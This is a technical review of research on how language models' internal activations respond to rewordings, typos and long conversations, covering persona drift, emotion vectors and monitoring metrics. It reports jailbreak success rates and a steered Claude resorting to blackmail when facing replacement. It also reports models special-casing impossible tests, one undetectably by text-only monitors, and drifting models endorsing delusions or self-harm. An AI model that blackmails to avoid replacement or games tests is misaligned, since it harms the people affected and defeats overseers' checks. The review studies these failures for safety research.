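These results are probably somewhat optimistic, because Hu and colleagues chose the layers using the same set of questions. But the displacement and the gain are linked to failure even when question difficulty is held constant. When the researchers compared a failed and a successful rewriting of the same question, the failed one had the larger gain in 78 percent of pairs and the larger incoming displacement in 68 percent.

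The formula transferred less well to ReClor, a set of questions that test logical reading. Qwen's margin alone reached an AUC of 0.956 there, compared with 0.926 for all three measurements. The formula also predicted that 10 percent of answers would fail, but only 2.5 percent did. Replacing the gain with the outgoing displacement raised the AUC to 0.978, but Hu and colleagues developed that version after seeing the first result, and Qwen gave only 15 wrong answers on this test.

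Some of the rewritten questions may also have changed meaning, in which case a new answer could be correct. An AI-assisted check of 600 rewritings rejected every example of three of the six types of rewriting. The AUC for Qwen was still 0.953 on the accepted examples, but these included only 19 failures.

### Why contraction does not guarantee stability

Hu and colleagues also warn that a gain below 1, which they call contraction, does not guarantee a stable answer. To see why, split the later displacement into a part along the earlier one and a part r at right angles to it:

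δ_b = (1 + q) δ_a + r

gain² = (1 + q)² + ρ², where ρ = ‖r‖ / ‖δ_a‖

When q is between −2 and 0, the layers oppose the disturbance. Suppose δ_a is (1, 0) and q is −0.5. If r is (0, 0.5), the new displacement is (0.5, 0.5), and if r is (0, −0.5), it is (0.5, −0.5). The gain is 0.71 in both cases. Suppose also that the margin was 1 and rises by 4 for each unit of the second entry. The margin becomes 3 in the first case and −1 in the second, so the second answer is wrong even though the disturbance shrank by the same amount in both.

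In Qwen, the squared gain was on average 0.44 higher for failed rewritings than for successful ones of the same question, and most of that difference (0.38) came from sideways growth.

The researchers then tested direction separately from size. For 44 questions, they gave a failed rewriting the sideways direction of a successful one, keeping the gain, q and ρ the same. This corrected 75 percent of the answers, compared with about 39 percent when they turned the displacement by the same angle in a random direction. The reverse swap spoiled 34 percent of the correct answers, while random turns spoiled about 1 percent. Wrong answers seem to depend on fairly specific directions, since a random turn often moves the displacement out of them but rarely into them. These directions differ between questions, so the experiment doesn't identify a single direction that engineers could block.

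Two further experiments show that reducing a displacement may not improve the answers. In Qwen, partly restoring the output of one attention or feed-forward block reduced the later displacement by about 10 percent on average but did not reliably improve the answers. In Gemma, Hu and colleagues pushed the activations of failed rewritings in directions borrowed from other questions, or in mirror images of those directions. Both brought the activation equally close to its original value. When the directions came from other types of rewriting, the mirror images reduced the later displacement by 2.2, compared with 0.9 for the borrowed directions, but corrected the answer in only 3 of 96 trials, compared with 5.

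### A ceiling on the gain

A measured gain describes one pair of texts. A Lipschitz bound is a ceiling that holds for every possible pair of inputs. A function f has the bound K if:

‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ K · ‖x₁ − x₂‖ for all x₁ and x₂

If one step has a bound of 2 and the next has a bound of 3, the two together have a bound of 6. The true maximum may be much lower, because the direction that the first step stretches most may not be the one that the second stretches most. The residual stream raises the calculated bound further, because it adds each block's output to its input. A block with a bound of 1 might return a copy of the disturbance, and adding that copy to the original would double it. Over 64 such blocks, the calculated bound is 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion.

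Standard attention has no ceiling at all if its inputs can be of any size. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, prove this by considering a token whose vector is zero. It gives every token the same score and therefore spreads its attention evenly. When its vector moves slightly, the scores change at a rate that depends on how widely the other vectors are spread. If each vector is a single number and the learned weights are all 1, the gain at zero is:

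gain = variance of the tokens + 1 / number of tokens

The gain is 67 for the tokens 0, 10 and −10, and 6,667 for 0, 100 and −100. In the second case, moving the first token by 0.001 moves its output by about 6.7. Spreading the tokens further raises the gain without limit.

Limiting the size of the inputs restores an upper bound on how much attention can magnify a disturbance. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the known bounds grow with both the size of the inputs and the length of the text. The normalisation step before each attention block limits the size of the inputs, but it can greatly magnify a disturbance when the incoming vector is small. An ordinary transformer may therefore have a finite bound that is far too high to be useful.

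### Training with a ceiling

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, built models with a known ceiling. They removed the normalisation steps, changed the scaling of attention and limited how much each weight matrix could stretch a vector. They also replaced the usual sum in the residual stream with a weighted average. With N layers:

new vector = (N − 1)/N · old vector + 1/N · block(old vector)

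If the block has a bound of 1, so does the average, however many layers the model has. This works only while the activations stay small, and the researchers had to relax the limits to get good predictions. They trained models with 145 million parameters on web text and measured how often each predicted the next token correctly:

| Ceiling on the gain | Training tokens | Accuracy | Largest activation |
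|---|---|---|---|
| none, standard design tuned for speed | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| none, alternative design | 0.7 billion | 37.4% | 1,464 |
| 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
| 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
| 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |

When Newhouse and colleagues set a ceiling of 10 on the gain, or how many times larger a disturbance can grow through the layers, the model lost nearly half its accuracy. To match the standard model, they needed four times as much training text and a ceiling of 10²⁶⁴, which is too high to rule out anything that could happen in practice. The actual gain is probably far lower, since the activations stayed small.

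The limits on the weights still let the models train stably without normalisation, whereas the same design without the limits failed to train. The models' small activations could also make them easier to store in few bits, but the contrast between 160 and 148,480 exaggerates this benefit, because the other model without a ceiling reached only 1,464.

There is some evidence that a low ceiling makes a network more robust. Newhouse and colleagues compared two small image classifiers that were both right about 45 percent of the time, one with a ceiling of 15.2 and the other with a ceiling of 7,618.8. The classifier with the lower ceiling kept more of its accuracy as they made stronger changes to the images to cause errors. Typos differ from these changes because they replace whole tokens and can move the first vectors a long way, in which case even a low ceiling allows a large change in the output.

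A ceiling also applies to changes of meaning. "5 mg" and "5 g" may differ by a single token, and a low ceiling limits how far apart a model can place them. This may be one reason the most tightly limited model predicted text so poorly, though Newhouse and colleagues did not test it.

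## Conversations that shift a model's character or emotional tone

A conversation can move a model's activations out of their usual range even if every word is familiar. Developers train chat models to play a helpful AI assistant, but the models first learned to predict words on text that contains many other characters, and some conversations lead the models to play those characters instead. Each reply also becomes part of the next input, so one odd reply can make the next one odder.

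### Extracting the Assistant Axis

The Assistant Axis is the difference between a model's average activations as the default assistant and in about 275 other roles. Lu and colleagues extracted it from Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. With help from Claude Sonnet 4, they wrote five system prompts (instructions that come before the conversation) for each role and 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work. Each model gave 1,200 answers per role and another 1,200 as the default assistant.

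A separate model then labeled each answer as a full performance of the role, a partial one in which the model still claimed to be an AI, or no performance. For each role, the researchers averaged the activations at a middle layer separately for full and partial performances, which gave 377 to 463 role vectors per model.

They then used principal component analysis to find the directions in which these vectors vary most. Between 4 and 19 directions accounted for 70 percent of the variation among roles. The main direction ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to reviewers, evaluators and consultants. Roles had similar positions along it in all three models, with correlations above 0.92.

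The researchers calculated the directions from the roles alone, so the method did not force the default assistant to lie so close to the consultants' end of the main direction. On the next nine directions, the assistant was much nearer the middle. However, the role vectors included partial performances in which the model still called itself an AI, so the main direction may partly measure how fully a model plays any role.

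To compute the Assistant Axis, Lu and colleagues used only the fully played roles and subtracted the averages at every layer. At the middle layer, the axis had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the main direction of variation in all three models. Lu and colleagues recommend subtracting the averages for other models, because the main direction of variation in those models might have nothing to do with the assistant.

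Much of this structure seems to exist before a model is trained as an assistant. Gemma's base model, which has not had that training, had nearly the same principal components as the chat model when it processed the chat model's answers. When Lu and colleagues steered two base models towards the assistant end, the models completed sentences such as "My job is to" with supportive jobs, like therapist or consultant, more often and with religious callings less often.

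### Steering along the axis

A direction can separate two sets of answers without helping to produce them, so Lu and colleagues tested whether the axis affects behaviour by adding a multiple of it to the activations at a middle layer, at every token. They used 50 roles close to the assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, which the models normally played while describing themselves as AI.

Steering Qwen, Gemma and Llama away from the assistant persona made all three more likely to take on a new identity. Asked where it came from while playing an economist, Qwen normally named the Alibaba lab that developed it, but the steered version answered that it was born in São Paulo. Gemma more often took on nonhuman identities, while Llama took on human and nonhuman ones equally often.

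At extreme steering strengths, Llama and Gemma adopted a theatrical style full of mystical, poetic language. Qwen more often invented a human life for itself, though in one example it spoke of praying to "the god of the code". Strong steering also made the text worse overall, so some of this strangeness may come from pushing activations far outside their normal range. But the mystical content is probably related to the steering direction itself, since steering the base models in the opposite direction reduced their references to religion.

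Lu and colleagues also tested 1,100 jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Each told the model to play a harmful character and then asked a harmful question. The models gave harmful answers 65 to 89 percent of the time, compared with at most 4.5 percent when given only the question. Steering towards the assistant lowered the rate significantly, usually because the model offered a harmless alternative. Steering away raised it only slightly, perhaps because it was already so high.

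### Which conversations cause drift

To see how a model moves along the axis without steering, the researchers had three other models (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) play the user. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas: coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion of AI. They then averaged the activations over each reply and projected them onto the axis.

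The models drifted only slightly during the coding and writing conversations and stayed within the assistant's range throughout. In therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI self-awareness, they moved much further from the assistant end. This happened in all three models, whichever model played the user. However, the users were simulated, and none of the tested models was among the most capable or trained to reason before answering.

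The researchers also grouped individual messages by content. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept a model near the assistant end. The model moved away from that end when a user disclosed emotional distress, demanded that it describe its own experience or accused it of hiding behind its training. Requests for a distinctive authorial voice also moved it away, although writing conversations stayed in the assistant range on average.

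### Whether drift accumulates

Lu and colleagues found that the latest user message predicted a model's position on the axis in its next reply much better than it predicted the change from the previous reply. They converted about 15,000 messages for each model into vectors that represent their meaning and fitted a regression. The message explained between 53 and 77 percent of the variance in position, but only 10 percent of the variance in the change. The word "drift" may therefore be misleading, since it suggests that a model moves a little further with every turn.

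Two simple rules help to interpret these numbers:

- position follows the message: position now = f(latest message)
- position accumulates: position now = previous position + g(latest message)

If the latest message alone determines the model's position, a coding request might always put it at 10 and an emotional message at 4. An emotional message then changes the position by −6 after a coding request but by 0 after another emotional message, so the message predicts the position perfectly but the change badly. If changes instead accumulate, and each emotional message lowers the position by 2, the message predicts the change perfectly but not the position, which also depends on everything that came before.

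The results are much closer to the first rule. The average decline over a conversation may therefore come largely from the messages, if users say more intense things as they go on. The model can still contribute, because an encouraging reply may lead the user to send a more extreme message, which moves the model further. The regression does not measure this loop or rule out an effect from earlier text. Some of its success may also come from telling coding conversations apart from therapy-like ones.

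The movement reversed in one conversation with Qwen. The user told Qwen, through a jailbreak, to act as a broker of insider information, and its projection fell. It fell further when the user asked about the broker's background, but rose when the user asked for explanations, such as how a hobby investor should do research. After enough requests for explanations, the projection returned to the assistant's range. Qwen then refused a request about obtaining a fake passport in half of the attempts, although it had complied with earlier harmful requests.

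### Drift and harmful answers

A model that has left its usual character isn't necessarily dangerous. Lu and colleagues combined the 275 roles with ten harmless questions to create 2,750 opening turns, then followed each with 440 harmful questions. The further the first reply lay from the assistant end, the more often the model answered the harmful questions, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. This distance therefore accounts for only 15 to 27 percent of the variation in the rate of harmful answers.

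The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave harmful answers more often. Replies close to the assistant end very rarely led to harm. A low projection is therefore a reason to look more closely at a conversation, but it doesn't distinguish an angel from a demon. The experiment also assigned roles through prompts, so the correlations may differ when a model leaves its character gradually.

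Lu and colleagues give examples of gradual change. In one, a simulated user became convinced that they had awakened an AI mind and mentioned that relatives were worried. Qwen replied, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". In another, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. When the researchers replayed the same messages with activation capping, which kept the projection onto the axis in its normal range, the models responded more safely. This suggests that the models' position on the axis contributed to the harmful replies, though a few chosen examples can't show how often that happens.

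### Much longer coding sessions

Fifteen turns is short compared with the sessions programmers now have with AI agents. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions, mostly software work, from users of Claude Code and Codex CLI. They compared 23 models from ten organisations on one session with 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps.

They copied the conversation at 12 points and asked the copy an unrelated question, so that the question could not influence the rest of the session. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of equal length and structure. A judge model scored each answer from 0 (out of character) to 3 (fully like the default assistant):

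drift gap = average score after filler − average score after the real session

When asked for its favourite programming language after filler, a model might say that it has no preferences, but after the coding session it might choose Python. The gap, averaged over the 12 points, ranged from −0.15 to 0.83 among the models with full data, and Ding and colleagues count 17 of the 23 models as shifting by at least 0.30. In an extension with models available in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20, while GPT-6 was near zero.

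This seems to contradict the stable coding conversations that Lu and colleagues observed. Differences between models can't fully explain the conflict, because Ding and colleagues found the effect after all 57 sessions in Qwen3 32B, which Lu and colleagues had also tested. But Lu and colleagues recorded activations while a model was answering coding requests, whereas Ding and colleagues changed the subject and scored the text of the answer. A model could stay in the assistant's range while it writes code and still answer a personal question less cautiously afterwards. Choosing Python is also a much smaller change than adopting a mystical character, and the model's answers about its identity still received nearly perfect scores after real sessions.

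Ding and colleagues make no claim about an internal change. Steering along the one axis they tested did not recover the behavioural score. The size of the effect depends on which judge scores it. For Claude Sonnet 5 across all sessions, the average gap was 0.165 with the main judge, but the average was positive with some of the five judges and negative with others. All five judges' scores showed some models shifting more than others, and simple counts of cautious and expressive phrases showed a similar shift in the main session.

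The gap was already present at the first of ten evenly spaced checkpoints and shrank slightly later, so it did not accumulate in these sessions either. Compaction, which periodically replaces earlier text in long sessions with a summary, changed the gap by only −0.03 on average over 169 cases. Text from an unrelated session, or from the same session in shuffled order, had a similar effect to the real history. The models seem to respond to real coding work in general rather than to the gradual effect of a particular session.

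Still, the results show that earlier text can matter even when the latest message is the same, a factor that the regression by Lu and colleagues left out. The session also caused practical problems. When told to output only one command, four Anthropic models broke the format more often after the session, and several other models wrote far longer answers. Newer models often followed such instructions almost perfectly.

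### Emotion-like directions in Claude

Researchers at Anthropic have also looked for directions that correspond to emotions. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write stories about characters experiencing 171 emotions, with 1,200 stories for each. For each emotion, they averaged the activations from the 50th token of each story onwards, subtracted the average over all emotions, and removed the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral text. They called the result an "emotion vector".

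These vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user says that their pain is gone after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol. The messages differ by a single digit. The early layers show no clear difference between them, but in the late layers the "terrified" vector is much more active for the dangerous dose.

The original evidence that the vectors represent concepts is weaker than it looks. Sofroniew and colleagues forbade the story writer to name the emotion, but a story about desperation still contains many words that often appear near "desperate". *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeats this kind of test with new stories and static word vectors, which give each word the same numbers in every context. Averages of these word vectors were enough to identify the emotions, even when the stories covered new topics and did not name the emotion.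 This result does not explain the Tylenol example, where nearly all the words are the same, or address what happens when researchers change the activations.

The vectors follow whatever emotion is relevant to the text at that point, including a user's or a fictional character's, so they don't reveal a lasting mood either. Still, on eight test prompts, their activity just before Claude's reply predicted the reply's emotional tone well (r = 0.87), better than their activity at the end of the user's message did (r = 0.59). Sofroniew and colleagues trained a classifier to detect a speaker's emotion even when the speaker was hiding it or talking about something else. It worked on similar dialogues, but on ordinary documents it responded mostly to passages with no obvious emotional content.

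This fits the finding that a model's position on the Assistant Axis depends mainly on the latest message. A model can still carry emotional context forward without an activation that stays high throughout the conversation, because attention can retrieve information from earlier tokens when it is relevant.

### Effects of steering on Claude's behaviour

Steering experiments provide causal evidence that emotion vectors affect Claude's preferences. Sofroniew and colleagues first had Claude choose between pairs of activities and ranked the activities with Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector while Claude read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, while adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303.

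They then used a fictional scenario in which Claude learns that an executive plans to replace it and is having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail in 22 percent of trials. The researchers used this version because the final one recognised the scenario as a test too often. Steering by 5 percent of the usual activation norm changed the result considerably:

| Steering | Blackmail |
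|---|---|
| none | 22% |
| towards "desperate" | 72% |
| away from "desperate" | 0% |
| towards "calm" | 0% |
| away from "calm" | 66% |

Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so the effect doesn't depend only on whether the mood is good or bad. Stronger steering doesn't always have a stronger effect either. Blackmail peaked at a low level of "angry" steering, and at a high level Claude exposed the affair to the whole company instead of using it as leverage.

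The same vectors also affected Claude's behavior on programming tasks. Seven tasks had tests that no honest solution could pass, so Claude had to admit failure or cheat, for example by writing code that worked only for the test cases. Claude cheated about 5 percent of the time when the researchers steered against "desperate" and about 70 percent of the time when they steered towards it. In one example, the steered model cheated without any sign of desperation in its text, so a monitor that read only the output would miss the cause.

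These experiments show that changing the activations can change behaviour, but they provide weaker evidence of how much the vectors contribute without steering. The "desperate" vector was more active on the versions of the blackmail scenario that led to more blackmail, but there were only six versions, and they could have differed in other ways. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that their results do not imply that the model subjectively experiences emotion.

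### Distress-like spirals in Gemma

Some models express what looks like distress when users keep rejecting their answers. *Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026) tested nine models by giving them impossible number puzzles and ordinary questions, then rejecting their answers over three to eight turns. Claude Sonnet 4 rated each response for frustration from 0 to 10, where 10 meant an incoherent breakdown. Another model rated a sample of 260 responses, and 78 percent of its ratings were within one point of Claude Sonnet 4's.

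More than 70 percent of eight-turn conversations with Gemma 3 27B received a score of at least 5, compared with less than 1 percent for models outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families. Gemma apologised, insulted itself and sometimes ended by repeating sad faces. Gemini 2.5 Flash also criticised itself at length but remained coherent. All these comparisons are based on the models' text, not their activations.

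Here the effect does accumulate. Gemma's average score rose from 1.5 after the first turn to 5.5 after the eighth, although the user gave much the same neutral rejection each time. The increase must therefore come from the earlier text, which includes both the growing list of failures and Gemma's own frustrated replies. The experiment does not separate the effects of these two.

A related test shows that a model's own side of the conversation can strongly sustain a spiral. Soligo and colleagues took extremely frustrated responses, cut them off near the end, reworded them and had several models continue. No model consistently recovered. Reassurance helped only partly. When the researchers told Gemma to stay calm and added encouraging remarks to each rejection, the average score in three-turn conversations fell from 4.3 to 2, but 10.5 percent of responses still scored 5 or more.

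The researchers examined internal activations in only one model family, Gemma. They listed about 1,200 tokens related to six basic emotions, then converted middle-layer activations into scores for those tokens, as if the model were about to produce output from that layer. They compared these scores with those from ordinary conversations. In one long response to an impossible puzzle, the anger score was 0.6 standard deviations above average by the end of the first turn, and sadness later replaced it.

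Averaged over 12 conversations, the scores for negative emotions were already elevated 20 to 40 tokens before Gemma first expressed emotion. Such scores can predict an outburst, but they may simply reflect the words the model is about to write. A version of Gemma trained to stay calm had much lower scores on the same text, so the scores don't depend only on the words already there. That training worked when it changed only certain middle layers, which is some evidence that those layers help cause the outbursts. This evidence is less direct than that from the steering experiments on Claude, which changed one emotion vector at a time. Soligo and colleagues leave open whether the outbursts reflect coherent internal states, role-play or patterns learned from human text.

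They attribute the difference between model families mainly to assistant training. When base models continued the same partly written responses, Gemma, Qwen and OLMo expressed broadly similar levels of frustration. Assistant training then increased it in Gemma and reduced it in the other two. Starting from neutral text, Gemma's chat model produced highly frustrated continuations 6 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for its base model and 0 percent for the Qwen and OLMo chat models.

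Sofroniew and colleagues found that assistant training made emotion vectors such as "brooding" and "gloomy" more active in Claude Sonnet 4.5 just before a reply, and vectors such as "enthusiastic" and "spiteful" less active. The shift was similar for neutral and emotionally difficult prompts (r = 0.90). Retraining a model can therefore change the normal range of an emotion vector, and a monitor calibrated on the old version may raise false alarms or miss real problems.

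## How to measure internal stability

A monitor's alarms depend on what its designers count as normal. Every measure of stability involves a similar choice, and that choice can affect the result as much as the formula does.

### Choices that come before the formula

Displacement is measured from a reference, usually the same question in its original wording. Shi and colleagues tested how much the choice of reference matters with EpiStableBench, the collection of 76,766 questions they put to 16 models. The new ranking of items by stability had a correlation with the original ranking of only 0.77 when they used a reworded question as the reference, and 0.71 when they used a reformatted one.

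Measures of output also need a baseline, such as the model's score on clean text. When Chan and colleagues replaced 5 percent of tokens at random, average negative log-likelihood rose less for four GPT-2 models than for two Qwen2.5 models. The GPT-2 models would look more fragile if compared only on the altered text, where their average was 0.44 higher, but it was already 0.59 higher on clean text.

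The choice of layer matters most when the effect is subtle. Shi and colleagues normally compute stability scores from the last quarter of the layers. Scores from layers 40 to 60 percent of the way through gave a ranking of the models that was almost unrelated to the usual one (a correlation of 0.14). At that depth, the last token's activation seems to contain little about the specific fact the question asks for. When the researchers replaced this activation between 40 and 50 percent of the way through, the model recovered the right answer in 38 percent of cases with the activation from the original question and in 36 percent with one from a different question. The choice of layer matters much less for large disturbances. In the small model that Suresh and colleagues trained on children's stories, any two layers gave nearly the same results for which stories had typos in 80 percent of their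 words.

Stability rankings also depend on which tokens are measured. Rankings based on the average over all the tokens of a question had correlations of only 0.16 to 0.56 with rankings based on the last token. Averaging over several rewordings can hide instability. If one rewording moves an activation by (1, 0) and another by (−1, 0), the average displacement is zero. In Qwen2.5-3B, 35 percent of the rewordings in the top tenth for individual displacement were not in the top tenth when Shi and colleagues averaged first.

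Measuring stability also requires someone to judge which texts mean the same thing. "Is 5 mg a normal dose?" and "Surely 5 mg is a normal dose?" ask about the same fact, but the second suggests the answer is yes. For EpiStableBench, 20 people checked that the altered questions kept their meaning. Each person checked a separate part, so there is no measure of how often two reviewers would have disagreed.

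### Cosine distance and the oversized channel

Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity:

distance = 1 − (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Cosine similarity ignores length. It can also make unrelated activations look alike if all activations share a large component. Suppose each activation is the sum of the same vector of length 10 and an individual vector of length 5, and all these vectors are at right angles to one another. Any two activations then have a cosine similarity of 100/125 = 0.8. Subtracting the average activation first reduces the similarity to 0.

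A single massive activation can have an even stronger effect. Take two activations with 4,096 channels. One channel is 1,000 in both, and the other 4,095 are 1 or −1, with opposite signs in the two activations. The cosine similarity is:

(1,000,000 − 4,095) / (1,000,000 + 4,095) = 0.992

A single large channel can dominate both cosine similarity and straight-line distance. Suppose an activation has one channel at 1,000 and 2,000 ordinary channels of magnitude 1. Reversing the signs of all the ordinary channels leaves the cosine similarity between the old and new activations at about 0.996, though it would be −1 without the large channel. The same reversal moves the activation by a straight-line distance of only 89, while lowering the large channel from 1,000 to 900 moves it by 100.

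One remedy is to standardise each channel by subtracting its mean over ordinary activations and dividing by its standard deviation. If the large channel has a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 50, a value of 900 becomes −2, which is on a similar scale to values in the other channels. However, standardising can exaggerate small changes in channels that hardly vary. If a channel with a standard deviation of 0.01 moves 0.1 above its mean, it gets a value of 10, even if no later block responds to the change. Deleting the largest channels avoids this but removes values that the model may need.

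### Mahalanobis distance

Channels often rise and fall together, and standardising them one at a time doesn't account for this. The Mahalanobis distance does:

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here μ is the mean of the reference activations and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how much each channel varies and how each pair varies together. Suppose two channels each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are both a straight-line distance of 1.41 from the mean, but their Mahalanobis distances are 1.03 and 4.47, because ordinary text rarely raises one channel while lowering the other. Neither point would look unusual if each channel were checked separately.

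This sensitivity requires a lot of data. For 4,096 channels, the covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and with 4,096 or fewer reference activations it has no inverse. Researchers can avoid this problem by keeping only the directions of greatest variation, but a disturbance in the discarded directions then doesn't affect the distance.

The formula also treats the reference activations as a single cluster. Suppose half the reference texts are English, with activations near −5 along some direction, and half are computer code, with activations near 5. The mean is 0, so an activation at 0 gets a distance of 0 even though no reference text produced an activation near 0.

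### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two sets of activations, such as those for all the tokens in a text before and after an alteration. Let X and Y be two tables with one row per token and one column per channel, after subtracting each column's mean:

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖²_F / (‖XᵀX‖_F · ‖YᵀY‖_F)

The subscript F means the square root of the sum of all squared entries. CKA ranges from 0 to 1 and equals 1 when the tokens have the same arrangement relative to one another, even if the whole arrangement has shifted, turned or changed size. This makes CKA useful for comparing two models whose channels don't correspond, but it can hide a disturbance within one model. If an alteration turned every activation by 90 degrees, so that (3, 4) became (−4, 3), CKA would still be 1, but the next block's output could be completely different because its weights would not have turned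 with the activations.

CKA removes a value that is the same at every token, but not one that appears at only a few. If a channel is 1,000 at the first of 128 tokens and 0 at the rest, its variance is about 7,750, compared with 1 for an ordinary channel. Because CKA squares these variances, it would stay above 0.999 even if unrelated numbers replaced the values in all 4,095 ordinary channels. Chan and colleagues reduce this problem by removing the five channels that vary most on clean text.

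CKA can also be high by chance when a text has few tokens. GPT-2 has 763 channels after five are removed, and two sets of 128 random vectors with that many channels would have a CKA of about 0.86. The figure should be lower for real activations, which vary mainly along fewer directions, but a CKA value still means little unless it is compared with the value for unrelated texts of the same length.

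CKA can also mislead because it matches tokens by row. If a typo splits one token into two, CKA compares every later row with one from a different part of the text. Chan and colleagues cut all texts to 128 tokens, which makes the tables equally long but does not realign their rows. They found the lowest CKA for random characters and keyboard typos, probably in part because of this misalignment.

### A projection's percentile in a reference range

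To measure movement along one meaningful direction, such as the Assistant Axis, researchers can compare an activation's projection with those of ordinary inputs:

percentile = 100 × (reference projections below this one) / (all reference projections)

If 12 of 1,000 ordinary replies have a lower projection than the current reply, the current reply is at percentile 1.2. A percentile is easier to interpret than a raw projection and doesn't require the projections to follow a bell curve. But any value below the reference range is at percentile 0, however far below it is. An alarm set at the first percentile will also go off for about 1 percent of ordinary replies.

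A mixed reference set can make an unusual value look ordinary. Suppose half the reference replies are from coding conversations, with projections near 10, and half are from emotional conversations, with projections near 4. A coding reply at 4 would be at about the 25th percentile of the whole set, even though it would be far below every other coding reply. The percentile also doesn't measure movement in any other direction.

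### The SAE energy score

The energy score that Suresh and colleagues used on misspelled stories adds a term for the SAE's reconstruction error to one for rarely active features:

energy = ‖x − x̂‖² / s + Σ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ)

Here, s is the median reconstruction error on the SAE's training data, zᵢ is the strength of feature i, and pᵢ is how often that feature was active in training. A feature with a strength of 2 adds 13.8 to the score if it was active on one training example in 1,000. It adds nothing if it was active on half of them, and lowers the score by 4.4 if it was active on 90 percent. A disturbance that strengthens very common features can therefore make an activation look more normal.

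In the small model, typos in half the words raised the average score only from 527.9 to 568.7, but scores for clean stories vary so little that a modest increase can be informative. With typos in 80 percent of words, a threshold two standard deviations above the clean average flagged 99.8 percent of the misspelled stories and 2.3 percent of the clean ones. Most flagged texts can still be false alarms when badly misspelled texts are rare. If 100 out of 100,000 texts are badly misspelled, the threshold flags nearly all of them, along with about 2,300 clean texts.

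Llama 3.1 8B averaged 771.8 on stories without typos and 858.9 on stories with typos in 80 percent of words. The two groups overlapped more than in the small model, probably because Llama's training data contained many typos.

### What it means when measures disagree

When 20 percent of words had typos, the energy score was almost uncorrelated with the Mahalanobis distance (−0.07) and with entropy (0.09), which is high when a model spreads its predictions over many tokens. When 80 percent of words had typos, the correlations rose to 0.66 and 0.43.

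Two measures can both respond to typos and still have a low correlation if other differences between stories affect them more. The published AUCs give a rough estimate of the correlation that typos alone would produce between the energy score and entropy. It is 0.07 at the lower typo rate and 0.44 at the higher one, assuming that the correlations cover equal numbers of clean and misspelled stories and that each measure follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups. These values are close to the reported ones, so the correlation seems to come only from the typos.

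The same calculation for the Mahalanobis distance predicts correlations of 0.24 and 0.75, higher than the reported −0.07 and 0.66. Under these assumptions, the two measures have a correlation of about −0.4 among stories with the same typo rate, so a story that looks unusual by one measure tends to look ordinary by the other. The reason is unclear, but how unusual a text is may depend on the measure, and two monitors that agree on badly damaged text may still disagree on mild cases.

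*How Perturbations Propagate* shows that the same problem affects comparisons between types of disturbance. Chan and colleagues altered 300 Wikipedia texts in six ways. This table shows the results for GPT-2 when they altered 30 percent of the characters, words or tokens. The change in generated text runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different):

| Alteration | Change in generated text | Negative log-likelihood |
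|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 3.9 |
| random characters | 0.88 | 7.2 |
| keyboard typos | 0.80 | 7.2 |
| random tokens | 0.58 | 8.6 |
| random words | 0.57 | 7.4 |
| synonyms | 0.42 | 5.4 |
| shuffled tokens | 0.39 | 6.0 |

Random characters do the most harm by the first measure, and random tokens do the most by the second. But the same rate can do different amounts of damage depending on what is changed. If each character has a 30 percent chance of changing, about 83 percent of five-letter words contain at least one change. More damage can also lower the negative log-likelihood. With random characters, it fell from 7.2 to 6.7 when the rate rose from 30 to 50 percent, probably because such text splits into many short tokens from a small set, which are easier to guess.

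Chan and colleagues also estimated the activations' intrinsic dimension, or roughly how many independent directions they vary in locally. For each of N activations, they divided the distance to its second-nearest neighbour by the distance to its nearest:

dimension = N / Σ ln(second-nearest distance / nearest distance)

At higher rates, random characters and typos lowered the dimension in GPT-2's early layers, while random tokens raised it. A stronger disturbance can therefore raise or lower the dimension, depending on its type.

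The measures agreed better in a more carefully controlled comparison. Chan and colleagues chose replacement tokens to make the text as improbable as possible, then compared them with random replacements at the same positions. In GPT-2, the chosen tokens raised the negative log-likelihood to 11.0, compared with 8.5 for the random ones. They also changed the generated text more, lowered CKA further and raised the intrinsic dimension more. Because the positions were the same, these differences must come from the tokens themselves.

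### Stability relative to other facts

Shi and colleagues calculate their stability score from the displacement that remains after they remove the shift common to all questions altered in the same way. They estimate that shift by fitting a rotation, scaling and translation to other questions:

D = remaining displacement / typical distance between two facts of the same type

stability = 1 / (1 + D)

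A stability of 0.5 means that altering the question moved the activation as far as the typical distance between two different facts. These are the results for five of the models:

| Model | Accuracy, facts | Stability, facts | Accuracy, maths | Stability, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 83% | 0.45 | 74% | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 87% | 0.39 | 76% | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 65% | 0.49 | 2% | 0.68 |
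| Gemma 3 27B | 81% | 0.59 | 62% | 0.78 |
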